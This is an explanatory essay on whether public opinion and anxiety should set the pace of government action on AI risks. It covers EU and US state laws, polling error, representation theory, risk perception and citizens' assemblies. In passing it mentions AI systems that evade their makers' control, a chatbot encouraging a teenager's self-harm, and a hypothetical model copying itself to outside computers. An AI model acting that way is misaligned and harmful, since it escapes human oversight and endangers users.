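# Should public opinion and public anxiety about AI decide how fast governments act on its risks?

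## What the question asks and where the law stands

The question is how much weight a government should give to citizens' opinions and worries about artificial intelligence (AI) when it decides how soon to act on the technology's risks. This is a matter of both democratic theory and practical politics. In many countries, most people tell pollsters that AI worries them. In September 2026, employees of leading AI companies publicly warned of human extinction, and two months later AI was an issue in the American midterm elections.

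Four kinds of risk dominate the demands for action. Misuse means that people use AI to do harm, for example to break into computer networks or develop a biological weapon. Loss of human control means that a system acts against its makers' intentions and they can no longer correct or stop it. Job loss includes both layoffs and hiring that no longer happens. Harm to users and people around them comes from ordinary products, such as a chatbot that encourages a distressed teenager to hurt himself or an app that makes nude pictures of real people. Politicians often raise several of these at once. Senator John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, wrote in a letter released on November 19 about cyberattacks, biological risk, systems that advance "beyond our ability to control them," vanishing entry-level jobs, household energy bills and farmers' water (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026). A voter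 who wants "action on AI" may mean any of these, and a law that deals with one may do nothing about the rest.

### Four meanings of "how fast"

Speed can mean how soon lawmakers take up a risk, how soon they pass a law, how soon the law takes effect, or how fast the technology itself develops. A government can be quick in one of these respects and slow in another.

Getting an issue onto the legislative agenda does not guarantee quick action. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the eleven bills had reached the floor of the US House of Representatives by mid-September. Passing a law can take years even when the political will exists. The European Commission proposed the European Union's AI Act in 2021, and the final text appeared in July 2024, according to the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).

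A law may also bind nobody for some time after it passes. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* shows the last major rules starting in August 2028, seven years after the Act was proposed. Enforcement may start later than the duties do. Companies that provide the most advanced models have had obligations under the Act since August 2, 2025, but the Commission gained the power to enforce them only a year later. In the meantime, according to the Commission, its AI Office gathered information from the companies and held technical talks with them about their safety practices.

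Slowing AI development is a separate question from how fast governments act, because a legislature could pass a disclosure law in a week without changing the pace of research. The proposals for slowing it are a moratorium, a limit on what models may do, or a ban on one line of work. Hickenlooper asked the Senate's next leader to consider banning recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems make themselves more capable without human direction. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, rejected any moratorium in September 2026 because he expected it would make the United States lose its advantage over China, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

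### Opinion, anxiety and salience

Public opinion is what people say they think or want when asked, usually in a survey. Public anxiety is how worried they feel. Salience is how much an issue matters to them compared with other issues, for example when they vote. A retired engineer may favor compulsory safety tests but not worry about AI, and vote based on housing prices, while her neighbor worries a lot about AI but has no view on any bill. Pollsters therefore need to ask separately whether people support a rule, how concerned they are, and which issues decided their vote.

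*The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026) cites an exit poll in which more than half of midterm voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their choice. The poll measures how important these issues were to voters, but its wording combines two subjects. A voter angry about a data center's effect on her electricity bill counts the same as one who fears an AI system that nobody can switch off.

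In a probability survey, researchers draw people at random from a list that covers nearly the whole population, such as all postal addresses, so that every adult has a known chance of selection. They then weight the answers so that the sample matches the population in age, education and so on. Because the draw is random, they can calculate how far chance alone is likely to have pushed the result from the true figure. For a simple random sample of *n* people, of whom a share *p* gave a certain answer, the usual margin of error is

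1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

For a survey of 1,000 people with an even split, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points. If the researchers repeated the survey many times, the range from 3 points below the result to 3 points above it would contain the true figure about 95 times in 100. Halving the margin takes four times as many people, and a subgroup of 100 has a margin of almost 10 points. The size of the country hardly affects the margin. When two surveys of 1,000 are compared, the margin for the difference is about 4.4 points, so a rise in worry from 50% to 53% may be due to chance. Weighting usually widens all these margins somewhat.

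The margin of error formula covers only the chance variation that comes from drawing names at random. It doesn't account for leading questions, or for the fact that people who refuse to answer may think differently from those who respond. Many online polls recruit volunteers instead of drawing names at random, so their margins of error also depend on assumptions about who volunteers.

### Delegates and trustees

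Suppose the surveys are sound and a clear majority wants faster action. Whether a politician should obey that majority is a much older dispute. In November 1774, Henry Cruger and Edmund Burke, both newly elected to Parliament, addressed the voters of Bristol. Cruger had spoken in favor of letting voters give their members binding instructions, but Burke refused to accept them. Burke told the crowd that a representative owes his constituents his judgment as well as his labor, and "he betrays, instead of serving you, if he sacrifices it to your opinion". He reasoned that laws should come out of debate, and that voters giving orders from three hundred miles away have not heard the debate. He added that a member represents the whole nation, whereas instructions would tie him to one town.

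Political theorists call a politician who acts as Burke recommended a trustee, and one who does what the voters want a delegate. Burke granted that constituents' wishes deserve great weight, and his own constituents could still vote him out. He supported freer trade with Ireland and relief for Catholics against local feeling, and in 1780 he gave up his Bristol seat when defeat looked certain. Hanna Pitkin argued in *The Concept of Representation* (1967) that neither role is complete by itself. In her view, a representative has to use judgment but owes people a good explanation if he persistently acts against their wishes.

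Burke's argument has some force for AI, since legislators can hear classified briefings and question specialists, and most voters cannot. But it also depends on open debate. Hickok and Rotenberg complain that Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, conducted much of the Senate's work on AI behind closed doors in 2023. Voters can hardly judge a trustee whose reasons they never hear, or know whether he listened mainly to the companies.

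### Three ways public opinion can count

Public opinion could contribute to a decision as evidence about the facts, as a statement of what people value, or as the political force that makes a law possible. The choice between delegate and trustee is easier to discuss once it is clear which role it would play.

Public opinion is useful evidence about AI's dangers if the public is likely to be right about them. The Marquis de Condorcet gave the classic argument for trusting large groups in 1785. If each person is more likely than not to answer a yes-or-no question correctly, and everyone judges independently, the majority will be more reliable than any single member, and with enough people it will almost certainly be right. If 101 people are each right 60% of the time, their majority is right about 98% of the time. But if each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is wrong about 98% of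 the time. The argument also assumes independence, and people who have all read the same alarming story do not judge independently. On this reasoning, public opinion is better evidence of what AI is doing in people's workplaces than of whether a model could help someone build a pathogen.

Even if specialists agreed that a new class of models carried a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of catastrophe and would also bring cures for several diseases, their expertise would not settle the value question of whether the cures were worth the risk. The people who would bear the risk and receive the cures have a claim to be heard on that question, whatever they know about computing. But their answer can rest on a factual mistake. Someone might reject the models, for example, because he believes the yearly chance of catastrophe is one in ten. Some researchers therefore look for considered opinion, the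 view people hold after receiving balanced information and having time to discuss it.

Public opinion does not have to be accurate or wise to be a political force. It works because politicians want to win elections, so how much voters care about an issue matters more here than how many of them agree. Hickenlooper's letter combines this electoral reasoning with warnings about the danger. He told his colleagues that Democrats had "a two-year audition" before the next presidential election and named AI safety as one of three priorities on which voters would judge them. A legislator who thought the public had misjudged the risk could still use its attention to pass a bill she favored on other grounds.

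### The law in December 2026

The European Union's AI Act is the broadest AI law. It bans some practices, puts detailed duties on systems it classes as high-risk, and has a separate chapter on general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents from providers of these models, examine the models and order changes. It can also fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's briefing *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

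The rules for high-risk systems were due on the same day, but the EU postponed them by amending the law. The amending regulation, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on July 27, six days before the deadline, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Stand-alone high-risk systems now have until December 2, 2027, and those inside products such as medical devices until August 2, 2028. One cause of the delay was that European standards bodies had not finished defining compliance in technical terms. They missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one standard by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's researchers. The Council, which represents the member states, also presented the change as a step towards competitiveness, in a statement carried by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS, *Artificial Intelligence*).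 The amendment made the law stricter in one respect. Since December 2, 2026, it has banned AI systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. Raposo (2026), who considers the Act too demanding, dismissed the changes as "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* and concluded that Brussels had only given itself more time.

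In the United States, laws on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, have come from the states. California's SB 53 was the country's first, and New York's RAISE Act follows it closely. Both require developers to publish a framework for managing severe risks and to report safety incidents to state officials (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act with amendments that brought it closer to California's law, according to *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* (Gluck, 2026). SB 53 sets the threshold for catastrophic risk at serious injury to more than 50 people or $1 billion in damage, and it also addresses models that evade their developer's control, according to The New Republic's *Risk Assessment*.

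SB 53 is milder than the bill that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed in 2024. That bill would have required yearly outside audits and incident reports within 72 hours, with penalties tied to the cost of computing power. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report and caps penalties at $1 million per violation, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, which compares the two. Other states have since adopted some of the dropped provisions. New York will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to report critical incidents within 72 hours, The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). The state's governor, JB Pritzker, argued that Congress and the president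 should be passing such laws themselves, as quoted in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026).

| Law | Became law | Main duties apply | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force August 1, 2024 | Bans from February 2025; general-purpose models from August 2025; high-risk systems from December 2027 and August 2028 | European Commission |
| California SB 53 | Signed September 29, 2025 | January 2026 | Gluck; The Paypers |
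| New York RAISE Act | Signed December 19, 2025 | January 1, 2027 | Gluck; The Paypers |
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed July 6, 2026 | Start of 2027; audits from 2028 | Dougherty; Morrison Foerster |

The three state laws work mainly through disclosure, and none limits how capable a model may become or how quickly a company may build it. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up.

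Congress has passed no comprehensive AI law, and the federal government has opposed the states' efforts, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, an analysis from CSIS, a Washington research institute. In September 2026, Roll Call found that no safety bill had enough support to pass. One bipartisan proposal would have required public safety frameworks while overriding state laws on AI development for three years. Another would have had the Energy Department test advanced models, and a third would have required a "kill switch". President Donald Trump called the issue a "hoax". In November the Democrats won both chambers, and Chris Van Hollen, who is challenging Schumer to lead them in the Senate, promised to move AI legislation (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*). The new majority may vote on bills that the previous one did not, but Trump can veto them. Overriding a veto takes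 two-thirds of each chamber, and Hickenlooper said his party would have at most 56 of the Senate's 100 seats.

Britain has no dedicated AI law. On November 30, 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and announced that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" on oversight and disclosure, according to the UK Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (November 2026). A parliamentary committee had requested a British AI bill in September, but Burnham indicated that international principles should come first, Business Quarter reported in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026).

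Some people would follow the public, arguing that those who bear a risk should decide how much of it to accept, so a lasting majority for faster action is itself a reason to act faster. Others distrust fear as a guide. They argue that alarm depends more on vivid stories than on actual danger, and that laws written under its pressure are likely to fail at their purpose. A third group would act early whatever the public feels, based on the danger alone, because some harms may be irreversible and a government that waits for proof or popular demand may act too late.

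## The case for letting public opinion set the pace

### Consent to risk

Advocates of giving the public a say over AI apply a principle similar to medical consent, which bars a surgeon from operating on a competent adult without her agreement, even if he is certain that the operation would help her. They argue that a few companies are creating risks for everyone else. Refusing to use a chatbot does not protect a person if criminals use AI to break into hospital computers or employers stop hiring beginners. The political theorist Hélène Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* (2026), argues that societies owe people a say in what they are being "both protected from and disrupted for". She criticizes a statement that more than 200 economists and AI researchers signed in July 2026, because it called on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to act and mentioned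 society only as a beneficiary.

Many American voters share her view. Gold (2026), in *The public wants a say in AI development*, reported a September poll of 1,502 registered voters in which Democrats and Republicans agreed that the American public, not Silicon Valley billionaires, should decide the future of AI. However, few people would choose billionaires over the public. Half of respondents thought AI was moving too fast, but AI came last on a list of 13 issues. The poll's sponsor was a new organization founded by Alex Bores, a New York politician whose failed run for Congress the AI industry had opposed.

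Taken literally, the consent principle would forbid almost everything, including driving, because every driver puts pedestrians at some risk and any pedestrian could refuse. The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson suggested in 2003 that exposing someone to a risk is acceptable if it belongs to a fair system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. Pedestrians put up with cars partly because they also ride in them and buy goods that trucks deliver. On this view, people can claim a part in deciding who gains from AI, who bears the losses when something goes wrong and how much danger is tolerable, and outvoting them does not violate that claim.

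The principle of consent does not always favor caution either. A patient with an incurable disease has not consented to waiting five more years for a drug that AI might have found sooner. Some of the people at risk also live outside the country that makes the decisions. People in Lagos could die from a pathogen made with the help of a model built in California, but they have no vote in American elections, so an American majority is a poor substitute for their consent.

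### Why experts and lay people rank risks differently

Suppose that one technology kills 1,000 people every year in scattered accidents, while another has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of killing a million people at once. Both cause an expected 1,000 deaths a year. Whether a society should fear them equally is a question of values. A disaster that kills a million people could also destroy a city and most of what its inhabitants had built, so someone can accept the arithmetic and still want to spend more on preventing the disaster.

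The psychologist Paul Slovic reviewed a decade of research on how people judge risk in *Perception of Risk* (1987). He and his colleagues had asked several groups to rank 30 activities and technologies by risk. Members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organization, and a group of college students both ranked nuclear power first, while a panel of fifteen risk experts ranked it 20th. The experts ranked X-rays seventh, and the League members ranked them 22nd. The experts' rankings closely followed the number of deaths per year, but the lay people's did not. The League members and students estimated that nuclear power killed fewer people in an average year than anything else on the list, so ignorance of the death toll does not explain why they ranked it so much higher than the experts did.

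To find out what else mattered, the researchers asked people to rate each hazard on a series of scales, such as how new it was and whether those exposed had chosen the risk. Many of the ratings rose and fell together, so factor analysis could reduce most of the variation to two dimensions. Slovic called one of them dread, which is high when people feel unable to control a hazard, did not choose it, think it could cause a catastrophe and believe that those who suffer are not those who benefit. The other is how unknown the hazard is, which is high for hazards that are new, invisible, poorly understood by science and slow to show their effects. The more people dreaded a hazard, the more strictly they wanted it regulated.

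In this research, consent measurably affects how people judge risk. The engineer Chauncey Starr estimated in 1969 that people accept risks roughly a thousand times greater from activities they choose, such as skiing, than from imposed hazards with the same benefits, such as food preservatives. Later studies found that choice mattered less than Starr had suggested, and that control, fairness and the potential for catastrophe also mattered. Slovic concluded that lay people sometimes lack information, but that their idea of risk is richer than the experts' because it includes legitimate concerns that death counts leave out.

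AI is new, hard to inspect and largely out of ordinary people's control. Andrew Mamo, who advised campaigns in the 2026 midterms, said that voters felt the world was speeding up and slipping from their control, and that they were not really angry about any one thing AI had done (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*).

Sometimes, though, the public is misinformed. Bostrom's *Risk Perceptions* describes a 1987 study in which experts at the US Environmental Protection Agency ranked 31 environmental problems and placed indoor radon and workers' exposure to chemicals at the top. In polls from around the same time, the public ranked indoor air pollution much lower and worried most about chemical waste and water pollution. Slovic's dimensions explain part of this gap, because a company chose to dump the waste, whereas radon seeps naturally from the ground and nobody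 is to blame for it. But radon still causes lung cancer, and a family that has never heard of it has not made a value judgment about it. Dread can also produce probability neglect, in which people react to how bad an outcome would be and give little weight to how likely it is. When the public and the experts disagree about AI, a government needs to know whether they would still disagree if the public had the facts.

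### Industry money

The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why a small group with a lot at stake often defeats a large group whose members each have little at stake. Suppose a safety rule would cost five AI companies $200 million each and be worth $10 to each of 200 million adults. The public's $2 billion gain would be twice the companies' $1 billion loss. But each company would have good reason to hire lobbyists, while nobody would spend a week in Washington for $10. Voters can partly correct this imbalance, because voting takes little effort and politicians need their votes.

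The AI industry has organized on a large scale. Leading the Future, a political network that launched in August 2025, said at the time that it had funding of about $100 million. Its backers include Greg Brockman, who co-founded OpenAI, and several well-known technology investors. According to Mills, its affiliated groups supported candidates from both parties to shape how the country develops and regulates AI. Bores, who had sponsored New York's RAISE Act in the state legislature, became a top target of the industry and lost his race. Other legislators may see his defeat as a warning, even though it does not prove that the money worked.

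Companies can also lobby after voters have decided. In 2020 Californians approved a ballot initiative that required the state's privacy agency to write rules on automated decision-making. The agency adopted them in July 2025 over the objections of consumer and labor groups. TechEquity's *How Californians Feel About AI* (2025) says that pressure from technology companies and other businesses had substantially weakened the rules. TechEquity is an advocacy group with a side in this dispute, but lobbyists did have many more chances to be heard than ordinary voters in the five years between the vote and the rules.

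In November 2026, public pressure prevailed where the question was local and voters could decide it directly. The side opposing development won 40 of 41 local ballot contests on data centers. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted or criticized construction and rejected 13 that would have helped it. Yet Brent Buchanan, a Republican pollster, found that AI came last among the issues that drove people's votes, at 1%. More than half of voters in an exit poll called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor, but they could name several such factors, which probably explains much of the difference. A senator who quietly weakens a bill on testing frontier models will probably lose very few votes over it, even though a town councillor who approves an unwanted data center can expect trouble.

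The industry is also divided. On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower improvement in AI models, and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed within hours. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international slowdown, according to *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026). But Nick Penniman, who runs the political reform group Issue One, said at the webinar Mills covered that some industry leaders invite regulation on the understanding that it will not do too much.

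The argument about money also assumes that money doesn't influence public opinion. A network with $100 million can advertise to voters as well as help candidates. If its advertisements change people's minds, a government that follows public opinion is indirectly following the industry.

### Whether people obey rules they wanted

Rules that match citizens' wishes may work better because people are more willing to obey them. Lundgren and Tallberg make this claim in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a seven-country experiment on regulatory preferences, but they base it on earlier research. Much of that research concerns legitimacy, the belief that an authority has the right to make rules. The psychologist Tom Tyler interviewed 1,575 Chicago residents for *Why People Obey the Law* (1990). He found that people who considered the authorities legitimate broke the law less often, and that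 their belief in legitimacy depended more on fair procedures than on favorable outcomes. If he is right, a government gains obedience mainly by giving people a fair hearing, even if it then decides against them.

This argument is fairly weak for laws on frontier AI, which bind only a handful of companies. Whether those companies comply will depend on the fines, the chance of detection and the damage to their reputation. The public's willingness to comply matters more for rules that millions of people must follow, such as a ban on making nude pictures of classmates. A popular law may also last longer, because repealing or postponing it is riskier for politicians.

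### Invented answers

All of this assumes that people have opinions for a government to follow. Philip Converse cast doubt on that in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964). He used interviews in which researchers had asked the same Americans the same policy questions several times, about two years apart. On a typical question, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if they had flipped a coin. Converse guessed that 18 of 20 members of Congress would have kept their positions. Ordinary people were steadier in their party loyalties and on school desegregation. They wavered most on whether government or private business should provide things like housing and electric power.

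Converse noticed that people's first answers predicted their third answers as well as their second answers did. If people had been changing their minds gradually, the more recent answer should have been the better guide. He concluded that the public contained one group with fixed opinions and another that answered at random. If a share *s* of respondents have fixed opinions and the rest flip a coin, the share who take the same side twice is

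*s* + (1 − *s*)/2

Setting this equal to 13/20 gives *s* = 0.3, so on a typical question only about three people in ten would have had a real opinion. The figure is rough because Converse's model fitted the question about government and private business almost perfectly but the other questions less well.

George Bishop and colleagues at the University of Cincinnati showed in 1980 that people will judge a law that does not exist. They asked whether the fictitious "Public Affairs Act" should be repealed, and about a third of respondents gave an opinion. Only about one in ten did when interviewers first asked whether they had an opinion. *Fictitious issues revisited* (Sturgis and Smith, 2010) found that a significant minority in Britain would also evaluate imaginary policies. People who said they were interested in politics were more likely to do so, perhaps because they felt they ought to have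 a view.

*Nonattitudes and American Public Opinion*, published in 1974, reexamined the interviews Converse had used and rejected his conclusion that only 20% to 30% of Americans had true attitudes. Someone may have a real opinion and still answer differently from one year to the next, especially if the question is vague or her opinion is near the middle. A person who mildly favors public housing could say yes in 1958 and no in 1960 without having invented either answer.

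Random answers also tend to shrink the majority in a poll rather than reverse it. Suppose that 30% of the public have firm opinions on an AI bill and favor it by 70 to 30, while everyone else answers at random. The poll will show 56% in favor, which understates support among people with firm opinions but gets the majority right. The poll can get the majority wrong, however, if its wording pushes people without firm opinions toward one answer. If those with firm opinions oppose the bill by 70 to 30, and the wording leads 60% of the others to say yes, the poll will show 51% in favor.

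A government can trust a steady public preference for safety more than a poll on whether developers should have 72 hours or 15 days to report an incident, because few people had thought about that choice before being asked.

### How a deliberative poll works

The usual reply to Converse is that governments should pay attention to considered opinion rather than to answers given on the spot. James Fishkin, a political scientist, developed the deliberative poll in the 1980s to measure it. *DeliberationBench* (2026) describes the procedure, which has six steps:

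1. The organizers draw a random, representative sample of citizens.
2. Participants answer a first survey on a set of policy proposals.
3. They receive briefing materials that the organizers have checked for accuracy and balance.
4. They discuss the proposals in small groups.
5. They put questions to experts who disagree with one another.
6. They answer the survey again, and the organizers compare the two sets of answers.

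Many organizers also give both surveys to a control group that takes no part in the discussions. If support for a proposal rises by 12 points among the participants and by 4 points in the control group, news or other outside events probably caused about 4 points of the participants' rise, and deliberation the other 8. Fishkin and others have often found large changes in average opinion, along with gains in knowledge. On complicated policy questions, members of opposing parties have also moved closer together. This is less likely on issues where people's views mainly express their identity, according to *DeliberationBench*.

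Researchers can do something similar more cheaply with a questionnaire. In a survey on AI, the Program for Public Consultation (2024) briefed each respondent on the policy options, presented strong arguments for and against each one, and then asked for a recommendation. Experts on both sides had reviewed the text, and the researchers had checked that a high-school graduate could understand it. The respondents did not talk to one another, so nobody could raise a point that the researchers had overlooked.

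A citizens' assembly is usually smaller than a deliberative poll and lasts longer. Its members write their own recommendations, while participants in a deliberative poll respond to proposals that someone else has chosen.

### What people concluded about AI

The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a citizens' assembly on AI held in Switzerland in November 2025. The organizers invited 7,000 randomly chosen residents of the French-speaking region to complete a survey, and 734 did. About 37% of them felt positive about AI's effect on society and 31% felt negative, while 70% wanted the authorities to regulate its development strictly. Forty people then met for four days over two weekends. They heard from specialists and members of parliament, chose five issues and wrote 20 proposals, including a federal office for AI, a tax or levy on providers whose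 AI causes lasting job losses, and an independent body to audit ethical standards.

The 40 members said that AI was developing "perhaps too rapidly for the pace of politics" and called on the authorities to act without delay. Yet they also reported a more favorable view of AI at the end than at the beginning, a statistically significant change. The first survey had asked about strict regulation but not about timing, so it is hard to tell how much of the urgency came from deliberation.

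In October 2025 Stanford researchers ran a deliberative poll on proposals from Colorado's AI Act, which covers algorithms that help decide who gets a job, a home or medical care. The participants were 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado, with control groups of 273 and 67, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*. They discussed concrete legal duties, such as what developers owe consumers. Ordinary polls are least reliable on questions of this sort. But the Act deals with predictive systems, so even a clear result would be little evidence of how urgently people want governments to control frontier models.

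*Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025) reports how participants' answers changed during a workshop on AI regulation held by the Taiwanese civic project vTaiwan in December 2024. Its consensus index, 1/(1 + *standard deviation*), rises as answers move closer together. The index rose from 0.44 to 0.47 on whether developers should be accountable for harm from AI content, and from 0.41 to 0.43 on whether governments should prevent AI from reinforcing stereotypes. Only 30% of participants changed their answer on whether the market should deal with AI's effects on industry. These changes are small, and they don't show whether participants wanted faster or slower action.

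Other deliberations mostly made people more willing to use AI, on certain conditions. Arnesen, Fishkin, Siu and colleagues asked participants about using AI in public decisions on refugees, welfare-to-work programs and parole. Compared with a control group, those who deliberated became more supportive, according to CDDRL, a Stanford center that studies democracy. In a forum on AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf, participants preferred low-risk uses but were open to medical and financial ones with safeguards, such as requiring the user's approval before the agent completed an action, Stanford FSI reported. An earlier forum on chatbots, sponsored by Meta, had 1,545 participants in four countries and a control group of 1,108. Chatbot users and non-users in that forum moved towards each other's views, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2024) found.

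Deliberation has tended to make people more positive about AI and more specific about the safeguards they want. The evidence that it makes them want governments to act sooner comes mainly from 40 people in Switzerland. These results give little reason to expect that informed citizens will demand a halt to AI or lose interest in regulation.

### Small groups and their organizers

The Carnegie Endowment points out that small groups can have a better discussion than a whole country but represent it less well. A random sample of 40 has a margin of error of about 15 points. The Swiss assembly was also not a simple random sample, because only 177 of the 7,000 people invited were willing and available to attend for four days. Those 177 were more often university graduates than the survey's respondents were (49% against 44%) and less often on the political right (7% against 11%). The organizers corrected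 for part of this when they chose the final 40, but they could not correct for whatever made these people willing to give up two weekends to talk about AI.

The organizers also decide what participants learn. The EPFL AI Center organized the Swiss assembly and helped pay for it, and Marcel Salathé, a professor at the center, gave the introductory talk. One of the final proposals was for lasting public funding of AI research, and it named EPFL among the possible recipients. The participants rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, and they may have been right. But people who have just learned most of what they know about a subject from one institution are poorly placed to notice what it left out. An AI company that pays for a forum invites the same suspicion, even when a university runs the forum.

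*AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) raises a deeper problem with deliberative polls, which show what the public would think about a limited set of options if it were better informed. If 200 people change their minds over a weekend and a government follows them, the other voters, who have not read the briefing, may feel that it has ignored them in favor of strangers. That would weaken the legitimacy the poll is meant to provide.

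More often, governments ignore the participants. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's essay collection *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance* includes warnings that people who participate online may have no influence unless institutions commit to acting on their input. President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on the proposals of France's Citizens' Convention for Climate "without filter", but the government dropped or diluted many of them. In 2021 the convention's members rated the government's response 3.3 out of 10 on average. In Colorado, legislators had already delayed the AI Act from February to June 2026 when the Stanford participants met to discuss it. A policy work group later drew up a new framework, according to GovTech.

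Ireland has a better record. Its citizens' assembly recommended legalizing abortion in 2017, and about two-thirds of voters agreed in a referendum the next year. An Irish parliamentary committee has since recommended an assembly on AI, as Irish Legal News reported in *Call for citizens' assembly on AI policy and ethics*.

### Could an assembly set the pace of AI?

Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, want a citizens' assembly that represents humanity as a whole to set the pace of frontier AI. They compare the race between companies, and between the United States and China, to a stag hunt in game theory. Hunters can catch a stag only if all of them keep to their posts, but each can catch a hare, a smaller meal, alone. A hunter who doubts the others will therefore chase a hare. Landemore and Tang argue that each company or country would likewise prefer a shared slowdown to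 a lead that might ruin everyone, but keeps racing because it expects the others to race. Outside evaluators could check whether a laboratory was keeping its promises, but rivals have little reason to trust the result if the laboratories hire the evaluators and define the risk thresholds themselves. Landemore and Tang therefore want a witness independent of both companies and governments.

Their argument depends on what the competitors want. If Washington or Beijing would rather win the race than slow down together, the situation is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In that case, no amount of reassurance would be enough. Even in a stag hunt, both governments would have to accept the assembly's authority, and neither has an obvious reason to let randomly chosen foreigners judge its most valuable technology.

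Time is the other obstacle. Ireland's assembly first met in October 2016, and the abortion referendum took place nineteen months later. Fishkin and the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman once proposed a "Deliberation Day" on which the whole United States would meet in small groups before an election. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* concedes that this would be a massive undertaking and would probably need legislation, and considers using AI moderators to involve more people.

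Landemore accepts that there may be no time for a full global process and proposes starting with a quicker one. AI companies would use their chatbots to consult hundreds of millions of people and produce a draft statement within months. People would then revise the draft in online discussions, and national and global assemblies could replace it later. She points to a 2023 experiment in which Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organization, collected principles for a model from about 1,000 Americans. In some areas the resulting model was less biased than the standard one.

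But a chatbot consultation would let the companies under discussion control the questions and the summary. Landemore admits that its legitimacy would be limited. She also cites an Economist investigation that found AI models' values are often more extreme than those of the average person in any of 88 countries, so a summary by these models could misrepresent the people consulted.

*What an AI citizens' assembly should and should not decide* proposes a narrower job for ordinary citizens that would not require them to react quickly. Before any dangerous incident, an assembly would decide what values officials should protect, how much risk was acceptable and how far emergency powers went. If an incident occurred, specialists would diagnose it and officials would respond. Another assembly could later judge whether the officials had kept within those limits. Citizens might decide, for example,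 that a company must shut down any model that copies itself to outside computers, and an official could then give the order within an hour. The government would have to promise in advance to abide by the citizens' decision.

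## The case against governing by fear

### The availability heuristic

A voter who wonders how likely AI is to cause a disaster has no statistics to look up. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman argued that people in this position judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind, a shortcut they called the availability heuristic. In 1973 they asked 152 people whether each of five consonants, including K, was more often the first or the third letter of an English word. All five are more common in third place, but words that begin with K are easier to think of, and 105 participants said first place was more common for most of the five.

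The shortcut works well as long as people remember events about as often as they happen. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2002), in *Probability Neglect*, used insurance to show how it can mislead. Many more people buy earthquake insurance after an earthquake, and then the number falls steadily as they forget. People on flood plains are much less likely to buy insurance if there has been no recent flood. Sunstein expects governments to make a similar mistake, controlling some small risks too strictly because people can picture them and neglecting larger risks that nobody pictures.

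People easily remember a chatbot that encouraged a teenager to hurt himself, because the story has a victim and grieving parents. They have no such story to remember when a company never advertises a job, even if this happens a million times.

### Probability neglect

The availability heuristic gives people a wrong idea of how likely a harm is, whereas probability neglect means that they hardly consider its likelihood at all. The best-known evidence comes from Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001), in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*. They asked people to imagine an experiment that carried some chance of a short, painful but harmless electric shock, and to say how much they would pay to avoid taking part. Other people answered the same question about a $20 penalty. The median answers were:

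| What people wanted to avoid | 1% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| A $20 penalty | $1 | $18 |
| A painful electric shock | $7 | $10 |

In one experiment, people would have paid $7 to avoid a 1% chance of a shock. Someone who would pay $10 to avoid an almost certain shock should pay only about ten cents to avoid a 1% chance of one.

People do not treat chances quite correctly even when only money is at stake. They usually give small chances too much weight and large chances too little. Tversky and Kahneman described this pattern in 1992 with the formula

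*w*(*p*) = *p*^γ / (*p*^γ + (1 − *p*)^γ)^(1/γ)

Here *p* is the real chance, *w*(*p*) is the weight people give it, and researchers estimate γ from people's choices. If γ is 1, people weigh chances correctly. For losses of money, γ is about 0.7, which means people treat a 1% chance roughly as if it were 4%. At that weight, they would pay about 40 cents to avoid the 1% chance of a shock, so something else would have to explain the $7.

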